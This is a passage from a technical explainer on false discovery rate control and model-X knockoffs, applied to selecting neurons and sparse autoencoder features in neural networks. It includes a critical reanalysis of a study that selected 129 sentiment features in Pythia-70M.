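In favourable conditions, the FDP stays much closer to its average than Markov's inequality guarantees. Storey analyzed a simple model in which each component is null with the same probability, the tests are independent, and the researcher fixes the cutoff in advance. Every component on the list then has the same probability of being null, independently of the others. If that probability is 10%, the number of null components on the list follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. A researcher can therefore calculate how much the FDP varies for a list of any given length.

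| Components on the list | Standard deviation of the FDP | Chance of an FDP above 10% | Chance of an FDP above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 percentage points | 26% | 7% |
| 100 | 3.0 percentage points | 42% | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 percentage points | 47% | Practically zero |

With a list of 1,000, a researcher could reasonably say that *about* 10% of the findings are false. The claim that *at most* 10% are false would be wrong almost half the time, because the FDP falls on either side of its average. Basu and colleagues saw this in a simulation with 5,000 tests, about a fifth of which tested relevant effects. They ran an FDR procedure with a 10% target 5,000 times, and the FDP was above 10% in roughly half of the runs. If they had used BH, fewer runs would have exceeded 10%, because BH's average FDP falls below the target when some components are relevant, and here it would have been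 about 8%.

Even the looser claim is unreliable for a list of ten components. Each null component in the list adds ten percentage points to the FDP, and one list in 14 is more than 20% false. Many interpretability studies report lists of about this length.

Correlation between tests can make the FDP unpredictable even for long lists. When tests are independent, null components that score well by luck are offset by others that do not, so the total number of false findings is fairly stable. But correlation can make many null components score well together, as in the example with 110 components, and averaging over a long list then does little to reduce the variation. According to Basu and colleagues, the FDP of standard procedures such as BH is often highly variable and may be skewed when tests are highly dependent, or when relevant effects are rare and weak. Luo, Ebadi and colleagues (2022),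 in *Competition-based control of the false discovery proportion*, also found lists with an FDP well above the target in simulated knockoff runs whose average FDP was on target.

In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of correlation on BH in biological data. They simulated measurements of DNA methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, at 10,000 sites in 100 samples. They divided the samples into two groups at random, so every null hypothesis was true, and looked for sites that differed between the groups. They repeated this for 10,000 data sets, with a target false discovery rate of 5%.

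BH's guarantee held, since it reported nothing in more than 95% of the data sets, whether or not the sites were correlated. But in the remaining data sets, when the sites were correlated, it sometimes reported up to 20% of all sites. Kanduri and colleagues found the same pattern when they shuffled the group labels in real data. In a data set with about 65 metabolites, small molecules the body's chemistry produces, BH reported nothing about 96% of the time but occasionally reported about 85% of the metabolites.

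Every nonempty list in these experiments had an FDP of 100%, as it would have without any correlation, but correlation changed the length of the false lists. Length matters because researchers often assume that if hundreds of components pass the test, some of them must be real. That inference is usually sound when the tests are independent, because an all-null study would almost never produce hundreds of findings, but it can fail completely when the tests are strongly correlated.

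Activations in neural networks are often correlated, as the hallucination-related neurons in Gemma 3 4B illustrate. Interpretability researchers can adapt a check that Kanduri and colleagues recommend, in which they shuffle the outcome labels many times, repeat the whole analysis each time, and record the length of each resulting list. If shuffled labels sometimes produce lists as long as the real one, the real list's length is poor evidence that any of its components are relevant. The check is less helpful for judging a list that contains both relevant and null components, because shuffling makes all of them null.

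### Studies that find nothing

An FDR of 10% includes the repetitions in which the procedure reports nothing, each of which lowers the average. Readers seldom see those repetitions, because researchers rarely publish a study whose list is empty. The relevant average for a reader is the positive false discovery rate (pFDR), which Storey defined as the average FDP of the nonempty lists:

pFDR = E[V/R | R > 0] = FDR / P(R > 0).

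If a study had only a 50% chance of finding anything, an FDR of 10% corresponds to a pFDR of 20%. If the chance was only 10%, the same FDR means that every nonempty list is wholly false. The two rates are nearly equal when a study is almost certain to find something, but researchers do not know this probability in advance, and they cannot infer it from having obtained a list. According to Storey, researchers have confused the two rates in practice, as in a 1998 genetics study.

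The same effect appears across a field of research. Imagine 100 studies of different behaviours, each with an FDR of exactly 10%. In 50 of them, every component is null. In the other 50, some components are so clearly relevant that the list is never empty. About five of the all-null studies will produce a list, and all five lists will be wholly false. The other 50 lists will be 10% false on average. If researchers publish all 55 lists and nothing else, the average FDP in the literature is

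(5 × 100% + 50 × 10%) / 55 = 18%.

All 100 studies used a valid procedure, and their average error rate is still 10%. For readers who see only the published lists, the rate is almost twice as high.

Benjamini and Hochberg considered the pFDR and rejected it as a target. When all components are null, it equals 100% for any procedure that ever reports anything, so no procedure can guarantee to keep it below 10%. Storey argued that a false discovery rate *should* be 100% in that case, and that researchers are not interested in cases where no test is significant. He proposed estimating the pFDR for a given cutoff instead of guaranteeing a level in advance. Both positions are reasonable. A procedure can control the FDR, while the pFDR is closer to what the reader of a published list wants to know. But the pFDR is still an average, and the proportion of false discoveries in an individual list can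 be well above it.

### Parts of a list

Researchers rarely give equal attention to everything they report. A paper may select 100 features with an FDR procedure and then describe the six most interesting ones. The guarantee applies to the 100 features together, not to those six. Katsevich and Ramdas (2018), in *Simultaneous High-Probability Bounds on the False Discovery Proportion*, warn that adding findings to such a list or removing them invalidates the guarantee. They also warn against running a procedure at several target levels and choosing the list that looks best.

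If the researcher picked the six features at random, the expected FDP of the six would be the same as that of the full list. Choosing the features with the strongest evidence would normally lower it. But researchers often choose features that are surprising or make a good story, and those features may well be null. If 10 of the 100 features are null, all six could be null in an unlucky choice.

Removing near-duplicates from a list can have the same effect. Suppose that 18 of 20 reported features are relevant but form three groups of six near-copies, and that the other two are null and resemble no other feature. The FDP is 10%. If a researcher keeps one feature from each group, the list has three relevant features and two null ones, and the FDP rises to 40%. It rises because the researcher removed true findings that were redundant, which is a sensible thing to do with SAE features.

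*Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018) proposes Focused BH for cases like this. The researcher specifies the filter, such as a rule for removing near-copies, as part of the procedure. Focused BH then estimates the FDP of the filtered list at each possible cutoff and uses these estimates to choose the cutoff. This controls the FDR of the final list if the filter and the dependence between the tests meet certain conditions. Focused BH does not help a researcher who picks favourites from the results without a rule.

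Stronger guarantees have the same limitation. Hemerik imagines an FDX procedure that reports 15 findings and gives 90% confidence that at most three are false. For any particular four of the 15, the researcher can conclude only that at most three are false. For any particular three, the researcher can conclude nothing from the guarantee, because all three could be false.

The problem is worst when the subset is a single finding. Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated their procedure with a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. At the 5% level, three differences were significant under Bonferroni and four under BH. The fourth was a reduction in deaths, with a p-value of 0.0095. Benjamini and Hochberg concluded that the claim about deaths now had appropriate support. However, the FDR guarantee covered all four findings together, and this one had the weakest evidence. An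 interpretability paper that singles out one feature from an FDR-controlled list likewise needs separate evidence about that feature.

### Where the average is the right guarantee

Benjamini and Hochberg had good reason to propose a guarantee about the average. When there are many tests, guarding against even one false finding makes it harder to detect real effects. In one of their simulations, all 32 tested effects were real, and Bonferroni detected 42% of them while BH detected 65%.

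The FDR is particularly well suited to screening. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of a company that tests many chemicals as potential drugs and then examines the promising ones more closely. A false lead wastes some effort in the second phase, but no one takes the drug based on the first phase alone. The company needs false leads to make up only a small share of its candidates over time. An interpretability researcher can use an FDR procedure in the same way, by selecting features from a large dictionary and then testing each one on new data. The follow-up tests need their own correction for multiple testing, and they need to test the claim that the researcher eventually makes.

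Some conclusions also depend on a list as a whole and can survive a few errors. Benjamini and Hochberg mention trials that compare two treatments on many outcomes, where the overall verdict stands even if a small proportion of the differences are false. The claim that a network has many features related to sentiment does not depend on any single feature either. Such a claim survives an FDP somewhat above the target, but not a list that is entirely false.

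The FDR also describes a procedure's performance over many studies, which is useful to a laboratory that runs the same kind of search repeatedly. If each search has an FDR of 10%, the average FDP over a large number of independent searches will be close to 10% or lower, as long as the laboratory counts the empty lists. This average gives every list the same weight, whatever its length. In the example with 110 components, the FDR was 9.1%, but the lists with false findings were twice as long as the others, so about 15% of the combined findings from many such searches would be false.

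## How model-X knockoffs select variables

The BH procedure needs a valid p-value for every component. Such p-values are hard to obtain for the conditional null, under which a component is relevant only if it adds information about the outcome beyond what all the others provide. Candès and colleagues simulated data sets with 500 observations and 200 variables and fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. The usual p-value of a null variable should fall below 0.1% one time in a thousand, but it did so 15 to 23 times as often, depending on how they generated the data.

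To select variables without p-values, the researcher creates a synthetic copy of each variable that is irrelevant to the outcome by construction, then checks whether the original predicts the outcome better than its copy does. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2015) introduced the method for linear models with at least as many observations as variables. The model-X version, by Candès and colleagues, works for any number of variables and any relationship between the variables and the outcome, but the researcher must know the joint distribution of the variables, meaning how likely every combination of their values is.

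### What a knockoff has to satisfy

Let X₁ to X_p be the variables, such as the activations of p components on a text. Let Y be the outcome, and let X̃₁ to X̃_p be the copies. The copies are valid knockoffs if they meet two conditions:

- Exchangeability: swapping any set of variables with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all 2p variables unchanged. For example, (X₁, X₂, X₃, X̃₁, X̃₂, X̃₃) has the same distribution as (X₁, X̃₂, X̃₃, X̃₁, X₂, X₃). Someone who saw only the unlabelled columns of numbers could not tell which member of a pair was the original.
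- No further information: Y is independent of the copies given the originals. Someone who already knows the originals learns nothing more about the outcome from the copies. This holds automatically if the researcher builds the copies without looking at Y.

Exchangeability requires each copy to keep the original's correlations with the other variables. In the earlier example of film reviews, the exclamation-mark feature predicts a favourable review only because it tends to accompany praise. Its copy accompanies praise to the same degree, so it predicts favourable reviews equally well. If the original predicted them much better than the copy, its correlation with praise could not explain the difference.

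Shuffling the data does not produce valid knockoffs. If a researcher gives each text the activations from another, randomly chosen text, the shuffled features keep their correlations with one another but lose those with the original features. Barber and Candès compared the two methods on 100 correlated variables, 30 of them relevant, with a target false discovery rate of 20%. The actual rate was 45.6% with shuffled copies and 12.3% with knockoffs.

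An exact duplicate of each variable meets both conditions but is useless, because the original can never score higher than its duplicate. A good knockoff therefore differs from its original as much as exchangeability permits. If the other variables completely determine a variable, as they might for features in an overcomplete SAE, its only valid knockoff is a duplicate, so the method can never select that variable.

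### Building the copies

The construction is simplest when the variables follow a multivariate normal, or Gaussian, distribution. Suppose their means are zero and their covariance matrix, the table of variances and covariances for all pairs, is Σ. The researcher chooses a nonnegative number s_j for each variable and puts these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix D whose other entries are zero. For each text, the researcher then draws the copies from the distribution

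X̃ | X ~ N(X − DΣ⁻¹X, 2D − DΣ⁻¹D).

The mean, X − DΣ⁻¹X, moves each variable's observed value towards the value predicted from the other variables. A larger s_j moves it further. Random noise with covariance 2D − DΣ⁻¹D then gives the copies the variances and correlations they need. Because of this noise, a second draw produces different copies and possibly a different list of selected variables.

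The resulting copy has the same variance as its original and the same covariance with every other variable. Its covariance with the original is that variance minus s_j. If all variables have a variance of 1, the correlation between a variable and its copy is therefore 1 − s_j. Setting s_j to zero gives a duplicate, and larger values make relevant variables easier to detect.

Correlations among the variables limit how large the s_j can be, because the matrix 2Σ − D must not have negative eigenvalues. If two variables have a correlation of 0.9 and share the same s, the largest allowed s is 0.2, so each copy has a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original. With many variables, using the same s for all of them tends to make the copies nearly indistinguishable from the originals. Candès and colleagues therefore choose a separate value for each variable, which makes the copies differ more from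 the originals but takes more computation.

Candès and colleagues give a general algorithm for variables that are not Gaussian. It draws a copy X̃₁ from the distribution of X₁ given all the other originals, then a copy X̃₂ from the distribution of X₂ given the other originals and X̃₁, and so on. This is exact but often impractical, because the conditional distribution changes at each step. They also propose second-order knockoffs, which match only the means and covariances, so they are exact for Gaussian variables and approximate for others.

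### Scoring each variable against its copy

The researcher next fits a single model that predicts the outcome from all 2p variables, originals and copies together. A common choice is the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Let Z_j be the absolute value of the coefficient for variable j, and Z̃_j that for its copy. The knockoff statistic is

W_j = Z_j − Z̃_j.

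A large positive W_j is evidence that variable j is relevant. A negative W_j, called a knockoff win, means the copy scored higher than the original.

Other measures of importance, including those from random forests and neural networks, are also valid if swapping a variable with its copy reverses the sign of that variable's W and leaves every other W unchanged. The researcher can tune the model on the same data, as long as the tuning treats originals and copies alike.

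The choice of measure can greatly affect how many relevant variables the method finds. In *DeepPINK*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018) computed W from the weights of neural networks. In a simulation with 200 variables and a nonlinear outcome, the method found none of the ten relevant variables with a standard network, but essentially all of them with a network that first paired each variable with its copy. The false discovery rate stayed well below the 20% target with both networks.

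### Choosing the cutoff

The remaining step turns the W values into a list. Barber and Candès call their rule knockoff+. For a target q, it uses the cutoff

T = the smallest t > 0 for which (1 + #{j : W_j ≤ −t}) / #{j : W_j ≥ t} ≤ q,

where # means "the number of" and the candidates for t are the magnitudes of the nonzero W values. The list contains every variable with W_j ≥ T. If no cutoff qualifies, the list is empty.

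The fraction estimates the FDP, much like the one in the BH procedure. Its denominator is the length of the list. Its numerator, one plus the number of knockoff wins beyond the cutoff, estimates the number of null variables on the list.

The table below applies the rule to 20 invented values of W, sorted by magnitude, with a target of 20%. Each row shows the result of placing the cutoff at that row's magnitude. The last column leaves out the "+1".

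| Rank | W | Variables selected | Knockoff wins | Estimated FDP | Estimate without "+1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 5.4 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 4.9 | 3 | 0 | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 4.2 | 4 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | 3.8 | 5 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 0 | 17% | 0% |
| 7 | −3.1 | 6 | 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 8 | 2.8 | 7 | 1 | 29% | 14% |
| 9 | 2.6 | 8 | 1 | 25% | 13% |
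| 10 | 2.3 | 9 | 1 | 22% | 11% |
| 11 | 2.0 | 10 | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 12 | −1.7 | 10 | 2 | 30% | 20% |
| 13 | 1.5 | 11 | 2 | 27% | 18% |
| 14 | 1.2 | 12 | 2 | 25% | 17% |
| 15 | −1.0 | 12 | 3 | 33% | 25% |
| 16 | 0.8 | 13 | 3 | 31% | 23% |
| 17 | −0.7 | 13 | 4 | 38% | 31% |
| 18 | −0.5 | 13 | 5 | 46% | 38% |
| 19 | 0.3 | 14 | 5 | 43% | 36% |
| 20 | −0.2 | 14 | 6 | 50% | 43% |

The estimate is at or below 20% at ranks 5, 6 and 11. The smallest magnitude at these ranks is 2.0, so knockoff+ selects the ten variables with W of at least 2.0. Without the "+1", the cutoff would be 1.2 and twelve variables would be selected. At a target of 10%, knockoff+ would select nothing, because its estimate never falls below 17%.

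Without the "+1", the rule does not control the false discovery rate. Suppose every variable in a study is null. The W with the largest magnitude is positive half the time, and when it is, a cutoff at that magnitude gives an estimate of 0/1, or 0%. The rule then reports at least one variable, and every variable it reports is a false discovery. Its false discovery rate is therefore at least 50%, whatever the target.

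Barber and Candès proved that the rule without the "+1" controls a modified rate whose denominator is the length of the list plus 1/q. With a target q of 10%, this adds ten to the denominator, so a list of five variables that are all false counts as 5/15, or 33% false. The modification matters little for lists of several hundred variables, but it can greatly understate the share of false variables in short lists.

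### Why knockoff wins estimate the false selections

The method works because the sign of W is random for a null variable. Swapping the variable's column with that of its copy reverses the sign of W. By exchangeability, the swapped activations are as probable as the real ones. The outcome is also as probable given the swapped activations as given the real ones, because neither column contains any information about it beyond what the other variables provide. The swapped data set is therefore exactly as probable as the real one, so both signs of W are equally likely.

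The argument also holds for any set of null variables at once. So, given the magnitudes of all the W values, the signs of the null variables' W values are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Relevant variables don't have this symmetry, and a good importance measure gives most of them positive signs.

For a fixed cutoff, let V⁺ be the number of null variables on the list and V⁻ the number of null variables among the knockoff wins beyond the cutoff. V⁺ and V⁻ have the same distribution because of the coin flips. The researcher can't observe either number, but can observe N, the total number of knockoff wins beyond the cutoff. N is at least V⁻, so on average it is also at least V⁺.

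In a single study, V⁺ and V⁻ can differ widely. If 20 null variables have magnitudes beyond the cutoff, the list will include ten of them on average. But 20 fair coin flips give 13 or more heads about 13% of the time. In those cases, the list contains at least 13 null variables, while at most seven null variables are counted among the knockoff wins used to estimate that number.

### From the estimate to the guarantee

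Barber and Candès turned this estimate into a bound on the false discovery rate. If R is the length of a nonempty list, then

FDP = V⁺/R = [(1 + N)/R] × [V⁺/(1 + N)] ≤ q × V⁺/(1 + V⁻).

The inequality holds in every run of the procedure because the cutoff rule keeps (1 + N)/R at or below q and N is at least V⁻. The last step of the proof is to show that the expected value of V⁺/(1 + V⁻) is at most 1. Only this step takes an average, so the guarantee covers the average FDP but not the FDP of a particular list.

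A small case shows why the expected value of V⁺/(1 + V⁻) is at most 1. If two null variables lie beyond a fixed cutoff, V⁺ is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the ratio is 0, 1/2 or 2 and its average is 0.75. With m null variables, the average is 1 − 1/2^m, which is always below 1. Without the "+1", the ratio would be infinite whenever V⁻ was zero.

The actual cutoff depends on the data, so the proof must also show that the rule does not tend to stop at unlucky moments. Raising the cutoff from zero removes the variables with the smallest magnitudes first. Suppose that four null variables remain, three with positive W and one with negative W. The ratio of positive nulls to one plus the number of negative nulls is then 3/2. The next null variable removed is positive with probability 3/4, which lowers the ratio to 2/2, and negative with probability 1/4, which raises it to 3/1.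 The average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5, the same as before the removal.

On average, the ratio does not rise as the cutoff increases, which makes it a supermartingale. A standard theorem shows that no stopping rule can raise a supermartingale's expected value if the rule uses only what has happened so far. Knockoff+ stops at the first cutoff that qualifies, so the expected ratio is at most 1 and the false discovery rate is at most q, for any sample size.

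The ratio in one run can still be well above 1. In the worked example, the procedure selected ten variables, and there was one knockoff win beyond the cutoff. If that win and five of the selected variables were null, the ratio was 5/2 and the FDP was 0.2 × 2.5 = 50%. The W values would be the same if all ten variables were relevant.

### The shortest possible list

Knockoff+ cannot return a short list at a strict target. The numerator of its estimate is at least 1, even with no knockoff wins, so a list of R variables meets a target q only if 1/R ≤ q. Any nonempty list therefore has at least 1/q variables, which is 5 at a target of 20%, 10 at 10% and 20 at 5%.

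Luo, Fithian and Lei (2022), in *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration*, call this the threshold phenomenon. At a 10% target, the method must select at least ten variables or none, even if several would easily pass a Bonferroni correction. In their simulation with 1,000 variables, ten of them relevant, knockoffs found far more of the relevant variables than BH at a 20% target but failed at stricter targets.

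When a behaviour involves few components, the minimum can push the FDP of every nonempty list above the target. Suppose only six of the tested components are relevant and the target is 10%. Any nonempty list has at least ten components, so at least four are null and the FDP is at least 40%. The false discovery rate can still be 10% if the list is empty in at least three-quarters of repetitions.

Luo, Fithian and Lei propose calibrated knockoffs, which apply a further test to variables that the ordinary method did not select. The resulting list always includes the ordinary one and can contain fewer than 1/q variables. The method has the same false discovery rate guarantee but takes more computation. They developed it mainly for linear models and describe an extension to model-X knockoffs. Other researchers lower the minimum list length by making several knockoff copies of each variable, which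 can make relevant variables harder to detect.

### When the distribution is only an estimate

All these guarantees assume that the researcher knows the joint distribution of the variables. Candès and colleagues argue that this is reasonable in some fields, because an experimenter may control the variables or have many more observations of them than of the outcome. Geneticists, for example, know a good deal about which genetic variants occur together. Candès and colleagues used such knowledge to build approximate knockoffs of about 378,000 variants in data on Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, and made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis.

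But exact knowledge of the distribution is "almost never available in practice" (Fan, Gao and Lv, 2023, *ARK*). Researchers usually estimate it and proceed as if the estimate were correct. The copies are then only approximately exchangeable with the originals, and the signs of null variables are no longer exactly fair coin flips.

*Robust inference with knockoffs* bounds the damage. Let P_j be the true distribution of variable j given the others, and Q_j the researcher's estimate of it. For each variable, add up over all n texts

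K_j = Σ log [P_j(x) Q_j(x̃) / (Q_j(x) P_j(x̃))],

where x and x̃ are the values of the variable and its copy on a text. This measures how strongly the data could reveal which column is the original to someone who knew the true distribution. If the estimate is perfect, K_j is zero. For any ε ≥ 0, knockoff+ then satisfies

FDR ≤ q × e^ε + P(K_j > ε for at least one null variable).

Small errors add up over texts, so a larger study needs a more accurate model of its variables. Suppose a study has 1,000 texts, 1,000 variables and a target false discovery rate of 10%, and each text contributes at most 0.001 to any K_j in either direction. Another result in the same paper then implies a false discovery rate of at most about 12%. If each text can contribute up to 0.01, an error of about 1% in the ratio of probabilities, the bound rises to about 55%.

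The theorem also requires the researcher to estimate the distribution from separate data. For Gaussian variables that each depend directly on at most k others, the paper suggests that it is enough to have many more than n × k × (log p)² additional observations. With n = 1,000 texts, p = 1,000 variables and k = 10, that is many more than about 480,000. These observations do not need outcome labels, so an interpretability researcher could collect them by running the network on more text.

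These bounds cover the worst case, in which the importance measure picks up exactly the differences between originals and copies. In that case they are nearly the best possible for small errors, since the paper constructs a selection method whose error rate rises by almost as much. But researchers choose importance measures to detect relationships with the outcome, so the actual false discovery rate is probably much lower than the bound in most applications. Simulations support this.

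Fan and colleagues reached more favourable conclusions by comparing the copies instead of their distributions. They showed that the false discovery rate approaches the target as the sample grows if the approximate copies are close in value to some set of perfect ones. The researcher does not need to know the perfect copies, and can estimate the distribution from the same data used for selection. Some of their results hold only for particular importance measures and when few variables are relevant. The results are also asymptotic, so they do not establish how far the false discovery rate might be from the target at a given sample size.

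*Robust inference with knockoffs* cites examples in which copies that match only the means and covariances fail to control the false discovery rate for variables with frequent extreme values. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) develops a theory of when Gaussian copies of non-Gaussian variables are good enough in large samples. Hemerik warns that the false discovery rate may substantially exceed the target in studies with many variables and an unknown covariance matrix.

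## Knockoffs applied to neurons and sparse autoencoder features

Researchers applied model-X knockoffs to the insides of neural networks several years before anyone applied them to SAE features. In *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) used them to find "critical neurons" in image classifiers, the neurons that carry the information behind a particular prediction, such as "goldfish". The outcome in their tests was the activation of the network's own output neuron for that class rather than a human label for the image, so their results concern what the network does.

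### Critical neurons in image classifiers

Vu and colleagues define critical neurons by working backwards from the output. In the last layer before the output, the critical neurons are the smallest set that contains all of the layer's information about the output neuron. In each earlier layer, back to the input, they are the smallest set that contains all of that layer's information about the critical neurons in the layer after it.

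Following this definition step by step is impractical because it requires estimating the joint distribution of many neurons. Vu and colleagues therefore tested each layer directly against the output neuron. They proved that every neuron a layer needs for predicting the output also belongs to that layer's critical set. The direct test may miss some critical neurons, but controlling its false discovery rate also controls the rate under the original definition. This guarantee applies to each layer separately.

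For each layer, the researchers ran images of one class through the network, recorded the activations, created knockoff copies and selected neurons with the knockoff cutoff. They then grouped the images by the selected neurons' activations and treated each group as a possible "mechanism", a distinct way for the network to reach the same prediction.

To test this, they trained two copies of LeNet, a small image classifier, to tell even digits from odd ones. One copy started from random weights and the other from the weights of a network that could already recognise all ten digits. In the second copy, the groups matched the original digits most closely when the researchers asked for five groups, which is the number of even digits. The match was weaker in the first copy. In CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, they found a group of 150 pneumonia predictions of which 36.7%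 were correct, compared with 60.6% of all the network's pneumonia predictions.

These results suggest that the selected neurons are informative, but they do not test the error guarantee, because nobody knows which neurons in these networks are null. Vu and colleagues define precision as one minus the false discovery rate, so their "precision guarantee" concerns an average. They set it between 0.9 and 0.98 for LeNet, but only between 0.4 and 0.8 for a larger classifier. A precision of 0.4 allows an average of up to 60% of the selected neurons to be null. They also ran knockoffs 50 times to get more stable results, but a list that combines several runs does not necessarily have the same guarantee as a single run.

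Another problem with using the network's own output as the outcome is that few neurons may be strictly null. The output neuron is typically a weighted sum of all the activations in the previous layer. Any neuron in that layer with a nonzero weight therefore provides some information about the output, unless the other neurons determine its activation. If few neurons are redundant like this, almost any list will have a low false discovery proportion (FDP). A neuron can correctly pass the test and still have very little influence, so calling it "critical" claims more than the test supports.

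### Related uses in neural networks

In *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023) trained networks to describe images by a set of learned concepts, then used knockoffs to select the concepts that predict an image's class. With standard training methods, the procedure selected more than 80% of the concepts. They attributed this to nearly every concept coming to depend on the class to some degree during training, so they added a training penalty to make the classifier rely on fewer concepts.

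*SCOP* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used knockoffs to make networks smaller. The researchers made knockoff copies of the training images and passed them through the network alongside the real ones, so each filter, a unit that detects visual patterns, produced a real output and a knockoff output. They then removed the filters whose real outputs did worst against their knockoff outputs. In one large image classifier, this removed 57.8% of the parameters and lowered accuracy by only 0.01%. But they chose in advance how many filters to remove, so their method has no false discovery guarantee.

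In *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, Liao, Shi and Xie (2026) used knockoffs to select a network's inputs, then deleted the least important weights at a rate they chose. Their target false discovery rate applies to the inputs, not to the deleted weights.

### Selecting 129 sentiment features

Enkhbayar described his November 2025 study as "the first application of Model-X knockoffs to mechanistic interpretability". That overlooks NeuCEPT, which had used them three years earlier to find neurons that explain a network's predictions. The study may still be the first to use them on SAE features. Its subject was Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and its data came from SST-2, a collection of film-review texts that people have labelled as positive or negative. The analysis had five steps:

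1. Run 4,096 sentences through the model and record the activations of 32,768 SAE features at layer 3.
2. Keep the 512 features with the highest average activation.
3. Estimate the covariance matrix of these features and draw a Gaussian knockoff copy of each one.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the human label from the 512 features and their 512 copies, with an L1 penalty, the same kind that the lasso uses.
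5. Calculate each feature's W as the size of its coefficient minus the size of its copy's, and apply the knockoff+ rule with a target of 10%.

The rule set the cutoff at 0.158 and selected 129 features. Their W values ranged from 0.158 to 1.553.

Several of these choices were sound. Enkhbayar chose the 512 features without looking at the labels, so this step could not favour features that matched the labels by luck. He used the version of the cutoff rule that includes the "+1", which the guarantee requires. He also stated the target and the number of candidates and released the code, which gives readers much more to check than many interpretability papers do.

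Reducing the candidates to 512 changes the conditional null. A feature now counts as relevant if it adds information beyond the other 511 candidates, rather than beyond the other 32,767 features. A feature with no special connection to sentiment could count as relevant because it is correlated with a sentiment feature that the reduction removed.

### The knockoff wins behind the list

Enkhbayar does not report N, the number of knockoff wins beyond the cutoff, but the other published numbers determine it if no two features have W values of exactly the same size. The rule requires (1 + N)/129 to be at most 0.1, so N can be at most 11.

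N cannot be less than 11 either, because the rule chooses the *smallest* cutoff that qualifies. Imagine lowering the cutoff until it takes in one more feature. If that feature had a positive W, the list would grow to 130, the estimated FDP would fall, and the rule would have chosen this lower cutoff instead. The next feature must therefore be a knockoff win, and including it must push the estimate above 10%. With 11 wins, the estimate at the actual cutoff is

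(1 + 11)/129 = 0.093,

and one more win would raise it to 13/129, or 0.101. With ten wins, one more would still leave the estimate at 0.093, and the rule would not have stopped. So there were exactly 11.

Enkhbayar also reports that 332 of the 512 features had a positive W. The rest of the table below follows by subtraction.

| Size of W | Positive W | Negative or zero W |
|---|---|---|
| At or above the cutoff of 0.158 | 129 (selected) | 11 |
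| Below the cutoff | 203 | 169 |
| Total | 332 | 180 |

The study's evidence about false findings is its 11 knockoff wins, which give an estimate of 12 null features on the list after adding the "+1". Enkhbayar correctly presents the 10% target as an expectation when describing the experiment. He later states that at most 10% of the 129 are false, which would mean no more than 12 null features, but controlling an expectation does not guarantee this. The published results would look the same whether the list contained 5 null features or 20, and it would not be surprising if the true number were several more than 12.

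### Features that the procedure did not select

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% "represent noise or spurious correlations". The second conclusion does not follow, because a feature that misses the cutoff may be either null or relevant but without enough evidence to select it. Testing more sentences would probably have moved some features from one group to the other without any change in the network.

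The procedure appears to have missed some relevant features. A null feature is as likely to have a negative W as a positive one, and 180 features had no positive W, so probably at most about 180 of the 332 with a positive W are null. That leaves at least 152 relevant features. The procedure selected 129 features, of which it estimates 12 are null, so its list contains about 117 relevant features and leaves out about 35. The figure of 35 is rough because the random signs of several hundred null features could easily shift it by 20 in either direction. It also counts only the surplus of positive signs, so it would miss relevant features that did no better than their copies.

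Enkhbayar's analysis probably missed some relevant features. The L1 penalty may have excluded near-copies of selected features, as it may have in the search for H-Neurons. Enkhbayar also used the same value of s for all 512 features, which tends to make the knockoffs so similar to the original features that relevant features can't easily outscore them.

The 25% figure also describes only the most active 1.6% of the SAE features in one layer. The remaining features may be more or less informative about sentiment. Enkhbayar suggests that simpler methods would mostly find false positives, but the study does not show this, because he did not run a simpler method, such as ranking features by their correlation with the label, on the same data.

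As further evidence that the selected features are real, Enkhbayar reports that their average W is 5.40 times the average size of W among the other features. He considers a ratio of two to three meaningful. He also reports a Cohen's d of 1.79, where 0.8 is conventionally a large value. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by a typical standard deviation within the groups.

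Neither number is evidence that the features are relevant, because Enkhbayar used W to form the groups, and the highest scores will always have a higher average than the rest. If all 512 W values were normally distributed noise and a researcher selected the top quarter, the ratio would be about 2.0, which is the bottom of Enkhbayar's range for a meaningful ratio. Cohen's d would be about 2.7, which is larger than in his real data.

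Enkhbayar also calls the features with the most negative W values (−0.297 to −0.445 for the bottom five) "actively misleading" and says that a method based on correlation would have selected them. But the theory predicts negative values for about half of all null features with a nonzero W, and among several hundred features some will be strongly negative by chance.

A negative W means that the copy received a larger coefficient than the original in this regression, not that it contains better information about sentiment. With another random draw of the copies, the sign might be positive. To test whether these features would mislead a simpler method, Enkhbayar could have reported their correlations with the label.

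### Gaussian copies of sparse activations

The false discovery guarantee requires the researcher to know the distribution of the features. In the abstract, Enkhbayar says that the guarantee depends on the standard model-X assumptions and that he approximated this distribution with a Gaussian. In the introduction, he incorrectly says that the guarantee holds "regardless of the underlying distribution".

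SAE activations are far from Gaussian. They are never negative, and most are zero on any given text. For example, the third-ranked feature on Enkhbayar's list is active on 5.2% of the 4,096 sentences, so it is exactly zero on about 3,880 of them. Its Gaussian copy has random noise added to every value, so almost none of the copy's values will be exactly zero and some will almost certainly be negative. The original and the copy are therefore easy to tell apart, which means they are not exchangeable.

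The error bound in *Robust inference with knockoffs* is uninformative here. A single value that the original cannot take identifies a column as the copy with certainty, and the bound then allows any false discovery rate up to 100%. That is the worst case, however, and logistic regression depends mostly on averages and correlations, which Gaussian copies approximately reproduce. The true false discovery rate could be close to 10% or well above it.

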